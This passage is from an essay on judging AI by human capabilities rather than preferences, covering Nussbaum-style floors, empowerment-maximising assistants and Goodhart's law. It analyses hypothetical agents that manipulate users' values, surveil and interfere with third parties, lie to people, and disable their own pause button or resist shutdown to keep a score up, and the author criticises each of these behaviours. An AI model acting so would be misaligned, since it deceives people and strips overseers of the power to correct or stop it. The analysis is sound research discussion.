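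Suppose an elderly woman values privacy more than safety, but her children install a device that monitors her at home. She may still be above every threshold, but she has lost the life she wanted, so the device breaches the life-plan condition. London and Heidari would accept paternalism only if it served the person's own values, she lacked a relevant fact, nobody could tell her in time, and the means were proportionate. Their example is a man who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong underground train. OpenAI had months to tell GPT-4o's users what it knew about the risks, so paternalistic protection would rarely have met this test.

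An AI system that meets the conditions is permissible, but it benefits someone meaningfully only if it improves her access to basic capabilities or helps her advance her life plan. A smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone usually does neither, while an assistant that helps a woman in early cognitive decline plan meals and shop within her budget could do both.

The model treats a person's values as fixed, and London and Heidari leave changes in them to later work, which is a serious gap for AI-shaped desire. If a companion changes what a woman values, the life-plan condition can give one result under her old values and another under her new ones, as happened with Bob and the conspiracy videos. The floor condition gives the same result under both, because its thresholds do not depend on what she wants. But it is lenient, since a system could reduce her from a hundred acceptable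 lives to one without breaching it. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and do not intend developers to automate compliance with it.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose a way for companies to check their own tools against Nussbaum's list. They focus on conversion factors, the conditions that let a person turn a thing into a capability. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. Their main AI example is an American health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It used past spending on health care to estimate need, but people without access to care spend little however ill they are. It therefore rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

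Ratti and Graves recommend an audit in which developers document how they built a tool and software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then discuss changes with the developers. For a hypothetical tool that selects diabetic patients for meal deliveries, these reviewers might find that the designers had assumed everyone owns a freezer and a microwave. The proposal is practical, but Ratti and Graves have not tested whether such audits improve real tools.

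### Dividing five units of help

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, distinguishes the measure of justice, which is what to distribute, from the rule for distributing it. Capabilities are a measure and a floor is a rule, so a developer could adopt either without the other, by maximising capabilities or by setting a floor for satisfaction. Sufficientarianism holds that a distribution is fair if everyone has enough, and *Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs* (2020) cites Nussbaum's theory as one version of it.

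Suppose a city has five units of help from an AI service to divide between Rosa and Tom. The city scores each of them from 0 to 10 on health, company and judgment, with a threshold of 5 for all three. One unit raises one of Tom's scores by 2 points but one of Rosa's by only 1, because she works nights and the service does not speak her first language.

| | Health | Company | Judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
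| Rosa at the start | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Tom at the start | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Rosa if the city maximises the total | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Tom if the city maximises the total | 9 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Rosa if the city minimises shortfalls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Tom if the city minimises shortfalls | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

To maximise the total, the city gives Tom all five units. The combined score rises from 30 to 40, but Rosa remains 4 points short. To minimise shortfalls, it gives Rosa four units, which brings her up to every threshold. If Tom gets the fifth unit, the combined score is 36, so securing the floor leaves the total 4 points below its maximum.

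*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in its model of alignment, raising floors never increases the best achievable total. A system can still secure the floors by maximising a weighted sum that favours people who would otherwise fall below them. In this example, a point for Rosa would have to count at least twice as much as a point for Tom. But the paper sets one floor for each person's overall welfare, which would permit the trades that Nussbaum forbids. If the city spent all four units on Rosa's health, her scores would be 8, 3 and 4, which still total 15, but she would fall short on company and judgment.

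Suppose Rosa has grown used to seeing few people and says she is content, while Tom is eager for more help. A preference standard would support giving the units to Tom. The capability floor supports Rosa's claim however little she asks for, and she remains free to ignore the introductions the service offers her. If the units go to her, Tom loses help he would have used.

### Less reason to remake people

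A system that maximises a score always gains from another point. Once it has given all the ordinary help it can, the remaining gains may come from changing people so that they score higher. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories, for example, earned a system more with every extra round. If the system only had to reach 0, it could do so by leaving Bob alone and would have no reason to convert him. If it had to reach 200, it would still convert him, because four rounds would be enough. A bounded target therefore removes the incentive only if the system can meet it without changing people in this way. The choice of measure also matters, since converting Bob would earn nothing on a measure of his capabilities.

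*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends that AI systems in general have bounded targets, meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pursuing any objective to the extreme. Bounded targets are technically possible for at least some goals. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of a chatbot's answers harmless once they scored above a certain level, and proposes meeting such a threshold instead of raising the score further. Gabriel expects AI to be easier to align with moral theories that maximise something, because the usual training methods also maximise, but mentions research on agents that are indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes.

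Even a system that only has to secure a floor can work without limit to make that floor more certain. Suppose Rosa now has enough company, and the system's reward is the probability that this continues. Her closest friend might take a job abroad, or the two might quarrel. The system could discourage the friend from applying, read Rosa's messages for signs of tension, and keep a reserve of possible replacements. These steps might raise the probability from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, but never to 100, so the system would always have a reason to do more. Nussbaum's requirement that capabilities be secure adds to this incentive, because it makes reliability part of the goal.

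A developer could tell the system to stop at 95 percent. That would help, but the system might keep gathering information to be sure it had reached 95. The developer also needs to limit the means the system can use. London and Heidari's life-plan condition would forbid interfering with the friend's career, since she has a life plan too.

### Where the line falls

A small change to a threshold can redirect most of the help. If the city sets the threshold at 4, Rosa is 1 point short on company, so she needs only one unit and the other four can go to Tom. If it sets the threshold at 6, she is 7 points short, and all five units go to her but still leave her below it. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) calls the question of how to determine thresholds "absolutely crucial", and Ratti and Graves find Nussbaum's own thresholds unclear.

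Nussbaum leaves the exact level to each nation's democratic process. She wants it high enough to make governments improve and low enough for them to reach. This seems reasonable for a state, because voters can change it. But for an AI system used in a hundred countries, a company may end up choosing the level. It would be more honest to use a range of levels than a single one. If Rosa falls short whether the level is 4, 5 or 6, the city can help her before settling which to use.

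A floor also gives no guidance on who should get what is left over once everyone is above it. Nussbaum accepts this because her list is only a partial theory of justice. She adds that some capabilities must be equal, not just above a minimum. A state that gave women half a vote each would insult them even if half a vote were enough to influence elections. London and Heidari use people's life plans to decide what matters above the thresholds, which restores most of the authority of preferences. That respects people's choices but still allows AI to shape what they want, as with the jazz listeners whom a recommender turned into country fans.

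### People who stay below it

Some people cannot reach a threshold whatever anyone does, so it matters how shortfalls are measured. If the threshold is 6, five units cannot bring Rosa up to it. If the city only counts how many people are above the threshold, it has no reason to help her, but if it adds up the shortfalls, it will help her as far as it can. Nussbaum takes the second view and says governments should move people closer to a threshold even when they cannot yet get them over it.

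Adding up shortfalls can be very demanding. If a unit raised Rosa's scores by only 0.1, five units would close half a point of her 4-point gap, while the same units would raise Tom's scores by 10 points. Someone could reasonably refuse to give Rosa the units in that case. But the city should first ask why the service helps her so little. If it were offered in her language and at night, each unit might help her as much as it helps Tom.

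London and Heidari let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, because a profound disability may put some levels out of reach. Nussbaum wants the same goal for everyone, including people with cognitive disabilities, with more help for those who need it, such as a surrogate who votes on their behalf. Nussbaum's rule is safer to give an AI system. If a system could lower the threshold for anyone it judged unable to reach it, the prejudice Barnes describes could become a reason to stop helping. The chatbot user who said her brain could not hold structure alone may need something like a surrogate to plan her day, and lowering the standard for her would hide that need.

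### When AI raises the price of taking part

Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what other people wear. Sen uses the example to explain why the same income can buy less capability in a richer society. AI could have a similar effect. Suppose Rosa writes her own job applications and used to get interviews. Once most applicants send letters polished by AI, employers expect that polish and stop replying to her. Her chance of finding work has fallen even though she writes as well as before.

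London and Heidari's thresholds are the same in every society, but their model allows for this case because social conditions affect what a person can achieve with her skills. The threshold for seeking work on equal terms has not moved, but a person now needs more to reach it. The city could give Rosa an AI assistant or persuade employers to judge applicants in another way. The assistant would be quicker, but people who want to write their own letters would have to choose between using AI and not getting a job. Changing how employers hire would restrict the employers instead.

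The same example shows a weakness in the floor as an independent standard. Even though the floor does not depend on what people want, a company may be able to raise its score by changing what they need. If the city pays for every person an assistant lifts above the threshold, the company earns credit for solving a problem its own product created. To prevent this, the city would have to compare how Rosa is doing with how she would have done if nobody had used the assistant.

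### Existing legal minimums and the UN's index

Some laws already set minimum standards for AI that users cannot waive by being satisfied. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, notes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems whose goals carry unacceptable risks. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The second ban resembles a floor for practical reason, but it regulates a system's conduct and does not guarantee anyone a level of ability. A chatbot that makes all of a user's decisions, honestly and at her request, probably does not breach it, even if she gradually loses the ability to decide for herself.

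California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closest to protecting life and health. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, such as referring the user to a crisis service. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a breach can sue, which gives them something like the claim Nussbaum wants citizens to have. These rules restrict adults very little, but rules about chatbots cannot give the housebound carer an evening with his friends.

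The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Reports draw on Sen's ideas. The 2025 edition on AI, *A Matter of Choice*, argues that AI's effects on people will depend on the choices societies make, and recommends using AI to complement human work. This is useful policy advice, but it does not set a minimum that any person can claim. Nussbaum criticized the reports for the same reason in 2003, writing that they compare countries without saying what a just society owes its citizens.

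The reports' best-known measure, the Human Development Index, also allows the trades that Nussbaum rules out. It multiplies scores for health, education and income and takes the cube root. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 therefore gets

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.74

which is the same as a country scoring 0.74 on all three. The scores are also national averages, so a country could rise in the index because AI had made people like Tom better off, while people like Rosa remained below the floor.

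## Agents built to increase human power: what happens when a capability measure is optimized

A floor tells an AI system when it has done enough. Some researchers have instead trained agents (AI systems that take actions of their own) to keep increasing what a person can do, without finding out what she wants. Their usual measure is empowerment, which in machine learning means how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Information theory gives it a formula:

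empowerment = I(her actions; the future state | the present state)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that her actions give about the outcome. Someone in a room with four unlocked doors to four different places has 2 bits, because her choice of door determines which of the four she reaches. If all four doors open onto the same yard, she has 0 bits.

This looks like a capability measure because it depends on what she can bring about, not how pleased she is, so persuading her to like the yard would not raise it. But an indicator that describes people's lives well may work badly as a target for a system that acts on them.

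### From moving boxes to writing code

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a small grid where heavy boxes hemmed in a simulated person trying to reach a goal. An assistant could move the boxes. One version guessed her goal from her movements and tried to help her reach it. The other ignored her goal and moved boxes so that she could reach as many positions as possible.

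When boxes surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the assistant that guessed her goal did best when it considered only two goals and one of them was right. She then always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. If the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, or left the true goal off its list, she succeeded only 50 to 55 percent of the time. It sometimes put a box on her goal, and because she then stood waiting beside it, her movements gave no further clue about where she wanted to go. With the assistant that maximized her empowerment, she always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

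Empowerment also depends on what a person can do with her options, not only on how many she has. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. Opening all four does no more for the person than opening two, because she can't fit through the third and the fourth leads somewhere she can already go. The door she can't fit through is like a legal right to vote for a citizen who can't get to the polling station.

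Empowerment is very hard to compute exactly in complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment, and uses it to train an assistant for a cooperative cooking game. Effective empowerment measures how much a person's actual behaviour influences what happens, while empowerment measures the most influence she could have.

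The change makes the calculation easier, but it also lets people's adaptation to their circumstances affect the measure again. Suppose a woman stays at home every evening. Her actions carry no information, so her effective empowerment is zero whether her front door is locked or open. Unlocking the door would not raise an assistant's score unless she also began to go out. In Sen's terms, the original measure is closer to capabilities, while the effective one is closer to functionings.

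Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the approach to language models that help people write code. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each next stretch of code was in existing programs, then trained the assistant to complete code only as far as it stayed predictable. The assistant writes the routine lines and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

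The method raised the success rate on 554 competitive programming problems by an average of 192 percent over an assistant trained on ordinary completions, with another language model playing the programmer. Ellis and colleagues also ran a study in which 18 people used two assistants for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them (78 percent) preferred the empowering one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and people accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other's. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

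The method avoids relying on preferences, yet the main evidence for it from real people is that they preferred it. The assistant clearly does well by a preference standard, and using it took away nobody's freedom, since people could ignore its suggestions. Judging it by capability would also require knowing what the programmers could do afterwards, which the study did not test. A beginner, for example, may still need to learn to write the routine lines.

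### The person the assistant does not work for

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this on a five-by-five grid with a user, an assistant that works only for the user, and a bystander with his own goal. The study used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment and others inferred the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

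| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as disempowerment in 27 to 96 percent of environments, but that range combines assistants with two different objectives. The rate was 27 to 56 percent for the empowerment assistants, and the worst figures came from assistants that pursued the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes him to remove it. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze him because they assumed that he moves at random when they calculated the user's empowerment.

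The empowerment assistants still did harm. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner that the user never needed to visit, so the assistant left it there. This second case also shows a weakness in using an assistant that acts at random as the baseline. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving him stuck counts as disempowerment, even though an assistant that did nothing would also have left him stuck.

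Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 new layouts they used, an assistant working only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user significantly less successful at reaching goals. The simulated worlds are tiny and the people in them never learn or object, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders. But neither a survey of the user's satisfaction nor a measure of the user's capabilities would reveal the harm to the bystander.

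### Counting the goals a person could attain

The most developed proposal, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, includes everyone the agent affects and draws explicitly on Sen. It defines a person's power by the goals she could attain. For each possible goal, the agent estimates the chance that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

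power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of chance²)

| What she can attain | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 goals for certain | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| 16 goals at even odds | 16 × ¼ = 4 | 2 bits |
| 1,024 trivial outcomes for certain | 1,024 × 1 = 1,024 | 10 bits |

Squaring gives reliability more weight. Without it, the 16 uncertain goals would give 3 bits and score higher than the 4 certain ones. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow any exponent greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly because it puts complete control and complete chance equally far from zero. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes. If she can choose freely among them, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the same one happens whatever she does, she has 0. If each has a one-in-eight chance whatever she does, the sum is 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, which gives −3 bits.

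The measure also accounts for human error. Suppose a person chooses according to the formula that developers apply to ratings, with her reliability β set to 3. With 4 options she has about 1.6 bits of power, with 19 she has 2.4, and with 100 she has only 1.5, because she often fails to pick the option she is aiming for. An agent maximizing her power by this measure would therefore offer her about 19 options.

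To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that protects those with the least power. At one natural setting it is

combined power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−power))

Suppose Rosa has 1 bit and Tom has 3, so the combined figure is 0.68. Raising Tom to 10 bits lifts it to 1.00, and giving him more power could not raise it further. Raising Rosa from 1 bit to 2 lifts it to 1.42. The formula therefore gives Rosa much of the protection that a floor would, though it is not a floor, because the agent always gains by adding power somewhere. Similar formulas make the agent prefer power that lasts and does not depend on luck.

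### What leaving out actual wants protects against

The agent does not know or guess what anyone currently wants. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham justified this by arguing that preferences change and nobody can reliably identify them. This design also removes an incentive to change what people want.

Consider the carer who talks to an AI companion in the evenings because he can't leave his wife alone. Suppose he has a 20 percent chance of an evening with friends if he tries for one, and can always talk to the companion. Suppose also that an agent weights each goal by how much he currently wants it, and that he gives friends a weight of 0.9 and the companion 0.1. His weighted sum is

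0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.136

If the agent persuades him to swap the weights, the sum becomes 0.904, a gain of 2.7 bits, but he still has only a 20 percent chance of seeing his friends. Without weights, the sum is 1.04 before and after, so changing his mind doesn't raise the agent's score. To raise it, the agent has to do something like find a sitter. If that increases his chance of an evening with friends to 90 percent, the sum becomes 1.81.

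The same feature would protect people who had stopped asking for much, such as the widows of Singur. The agent would gain by making treatment available to them whether or not they asked for it.

### A lamp or a sitter

A measure of power that ignores what people want counts all possible goals equally. Suppose the carer can reliably do any of four things in the evening, which gives him 2 bits of power. A sitter would let him do four more, for 3 bits. A lamp that he can set to any of 1,024 colours would let him combine each of the four original activities with each colour, for 2 + 10 = 12 bits. An agent maximising the carer's power would therefore buy the lamp instead of hiring the sitter.

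Sen would reject Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power. He defines the freedom that matters as the freedom to lead a life one has reason to value, and he criticised economists who proposed ranking sets of options by how many they contain. He argued that three options a person considers bad, awful and gruesome give her less freedom than three she considers good, excellent and superb. The measure is closer to Carter's view that freedom has a value regardless of what the options are. But Carter considers this one part of freedom's value, and an agent that optimizes the measure would treat it as the whole.

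Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variants than others, which distorts the count, and they suggest treating each possible state of the world as one goal. That would not help with the lamp, since every colour is a different state. The result would still depend on how finely the agent's model of the world describes lamps compared with friendship.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest deriving the set of possible goals from what language models have learnt about human goals. This would probably exclude most of the colours. But if few of the people who wrote the models' training text thought a brick worker like Jayamma could want promotion, her promotion might be excluded too. Changes in her own wants would then not affect the agent, but the expectations of everyone around her still would. To know which options matter without copying what people already want, the agent needs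 an account of what people have reason to value, from a list like Nussbaum's or from the public discussion that Sen prefers. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are difficult to compile.

Commitments raise a related problem. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant to stop families from having children. People exercise their freedom partly by giving up options, as when they marry, take vows or train for a profession. Myers and colleagues prove that raising effective empowerment tends to help people get what they want, but the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, which would mean that they care about holidays as often as they care about children.

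Heitzig and Potham's agent would not refuse such a request outright, since carrying it out is one of the goals it has to keep attainable, but it would delay for a time that depends on the chance of a mistake. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay lowers the value of success by 1 percent. If the agent obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she meant is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, the chance is 0.964, and if it asks twice, 0.958, so it asks once. That is a small restriction, and most people would welcome it before an irreversible decision. But if the agent's objective also includes how much she can still choose later, delay is valuable in itself, and someone who has made up her mind might find it hard to get past the questions.

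### How the agent might keep the score up

Heitzig and Potham describe several other behaviours that their objective would probably produce. The agent might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make everyone worse at attaining their goals. For example, it might tell every job applicant that hardly anyone still asks relatives for help, and enough of them might then rely on their qualifications to make the claim true. Everyone's power might rise, but the agent would have lied to all of them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the agent's model predicts.

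The agent would also usually prevent people from destroying it, because losing its help would permanently reduce their power. Pausing it is less serious, but whether the agent allows that depends on how much people need it. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at each opportunity is below about one in eleven. Heitzig and Potham approximate this cutoff as 1 divided by the gap between the two power figures, so with a gap of 50 bits it would be about one in fifty.

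This result is especially troubling for people who prefer to depend on AI. If a woman's skills decline while she relies on the agent, the gap grows, and the agent has more reason to disable the button. If its users had come to need it enough, an agent of this kind in GPT-4o's position would have raised its score by blocking its own withdrawal.

Heitzig and Potham say it's unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the agent measures it. But the measure may be wrong, and people who can't switch the agent off can't correct it. Pressing the off button also expresses a preference, and overriding that preference would take away freedom as directly as in any of the cases so far.

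One proposal for limiting dependence is to make the agent assume that it may break down. Suppose one policy gives a woman 10 bits of power with the agent's help and 2 without it, while another teaches her more and gives her 9 and 6. If the agent will always be there, the first policy is better. If it is available only 70 percent of the time, the averages are 7.6 and 8.1, so teaching is better. The proposed formula gives low values more weight than an average does, so it would favor teaching even with a much smaller chance of breakdown. The agent would then gain by preserving skills that the woman may not care about keeping, though she could still decline the lessons.

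### When a capability indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law says that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. The law also applies when we measure what people can do instead of what they want. In the 2000s, Atlanta's public schools set their staff targets for pupils' scores on state tests, and the scores rose. In 2011, investigators working for Georgia's governor reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and implicated 178 educators. Some teachers had changed pupils' wrong answers to right ones.

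A reading test is a capability indicator. It measures how well children read, not whether they enjoy reading or are content with their ability, so adaptive preferences could not raise their scores. The scores still became unreliable, because adults under pressure could change them without teaching anyone. Children who could not read went untaught, and their false scores also made it look as if they needed no help.

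Proposals to judge AI by human flourishing face the same risk. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine surveys with administrative and behavioural records, because surveys alone are too slow and costly for companies that are adopting AI quickly. Their headline figure, Return on Flourishing, is

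return = change in flourishing / resources invested

Dividing by cost makes sense for an investment, but it also rewards cheap ways of raising the score. Suppose a service for lonely people can spend £100 a head on introductions and raise their reported wellbeing by 4 points, or spend £10 a head on a chatbot that persuades them to expect less company and raise it by 2. The introductions return 0.04 points per pound and the chatbot 0.2. The surveys in the proposal include questions on hope, inner peace and satisfaction with relationships, and scores on all of these could rise when people lower their expectations, as satisfaction scores do.

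The records that accompany the surveys avoid this problem, but each indicator captures only part of what matters, and a system that optimizes one may damage the rest. Ruan and colleagues warn that sickness absence may rise because people are ill or because they can finally take time off. They also list divorce rates among the useful indicators of relational wellbeing. By that measure, Vasanti's escape from a violent husband would have counted as a deterioration, and a system with a target for fewer divorces would have favoured keeping her with him.

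Other indicators, such as the healthcare coverage and access to mental-health services that Ruan and colleagues include, can also rise without people gaining the capability they are meant to measure. A government agency could raise coverage by enrolling people in an insurance scheme whose nearest clinic is a day's journey away, just as a school system could raise enrolment without teaching more children to read. Heitzig and Potham's measure is better here, because it counts the chance that a person would actually attain a goal. But the agent estimates that chance from its own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. An agent could then overestimate a person's chance of getting care at a clinic she will never reach.

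Maximising a measure of power may do the most harm to whatever the measure leaves out. Heitzig and Potham expect their own metric to miss subtle but important aspects of power, and they warn that fully maximising it could drive these to bad levels. The bystander in the corner is a simple example. The assistant was not trying to harm him, but no term in its objective depended on moving the box.

### Remedies

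Heitzig and Potham's first safeguard is soft maximisation. The agent usually picks actions that score well but does not always pick the best, according to the rule

chance of choosing an action ∝ 2^(β × its score in bits)

With β at 1, the agent is twice as likely to choose an action that scores 1 bit higher. The lamp scores 9 bits higher than the sitter, so the agent would choose it 2⁹ = 512 times as often. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces that to about twice as often, but then the agent would choose an action with a real 1-bit improvement only 7 percent more often than one without it. Soft maximisation therefore limits the damage from small errors in the measure, but does little about the very large errors that can come from counting trivial options.

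Ruan and colleagues rely on several measures at once. They would normally let a company expand an AI project only if it meets five conditions.

1. The overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important kind of wellbeing falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under different weights and measures.
5. The project does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

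In one hypothetical example, a firm brings generative AI into about 2,000 jobs, and output rises by 15 percent while errors fall by 12 percent. Even with these gains, the project fails if workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work, and the firm has to redesign it. This standard is clearly better than judging the project by profit or customers' ratings, and it would restrict the firm without restricting the workers.

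Adding measures helps only if they can't all go wrong together. A chatbot that lowers people's expectations could improve their answers on loneliness, hope and life satisfaction at the same time, so three surveys would protect little better than one. A count of how often people see friends, or a test of what they can do unaided, would fail for different reasons. Ruan and colleagues also want to put flourishing into AI systems' objective functions, with a weight that grows as AI makes production abundant. Yet they say the return is not ready to serve as a reward function and should guide decisions rather than be maximised automatically. Using it only to guide decisions is safer, because a company reviewing a project once a year has far fewer chances to exploit a flawed indicator than a system that adjusts its behaviour after every conversation.

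Outside audits would make the indicators harder to game. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail, and Ruan and colleagues want independent validation. Neither proposal has been tested this way yet. In the Atlanta case, state officials examined the answer sheets and found classes with improbably many answers changed from wrong to right. Nobody had set targets for erasures, so they were still reliable evidence. An auditor of an empowering agent could likewise check things that do not affect its reward, such as whether the carer has actually been out. If developers then added that check to the reward, the auditor would need a different one.

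The most promising remedy is to use the measure as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham describe an agent that does what its user asks, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. Such an agent has no reason to buy lamps or keep adding options nobody asked for. It would still serve its user's wants, including any it had shaped, but not by leaving people less able to do other things.

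To make the constraint safer, developers would need a separate limit for each important capability, as in London and Heidari's floor condition, and so would need a list of those capabilities after all. With a single total, a gain in trivial options could hide a serious loss. If the carer got the lamp and lost all but one of his four evening activities, his power would rise from 2 bits to 10, and the constraint would allow it. Developers would also need an exception for shutdown. If people depend on the agent, shutting it down reduces their power, so a strict constraint would forbid the agent to cooperate. People should be able to switch it off even when doing so would lower their measured power.
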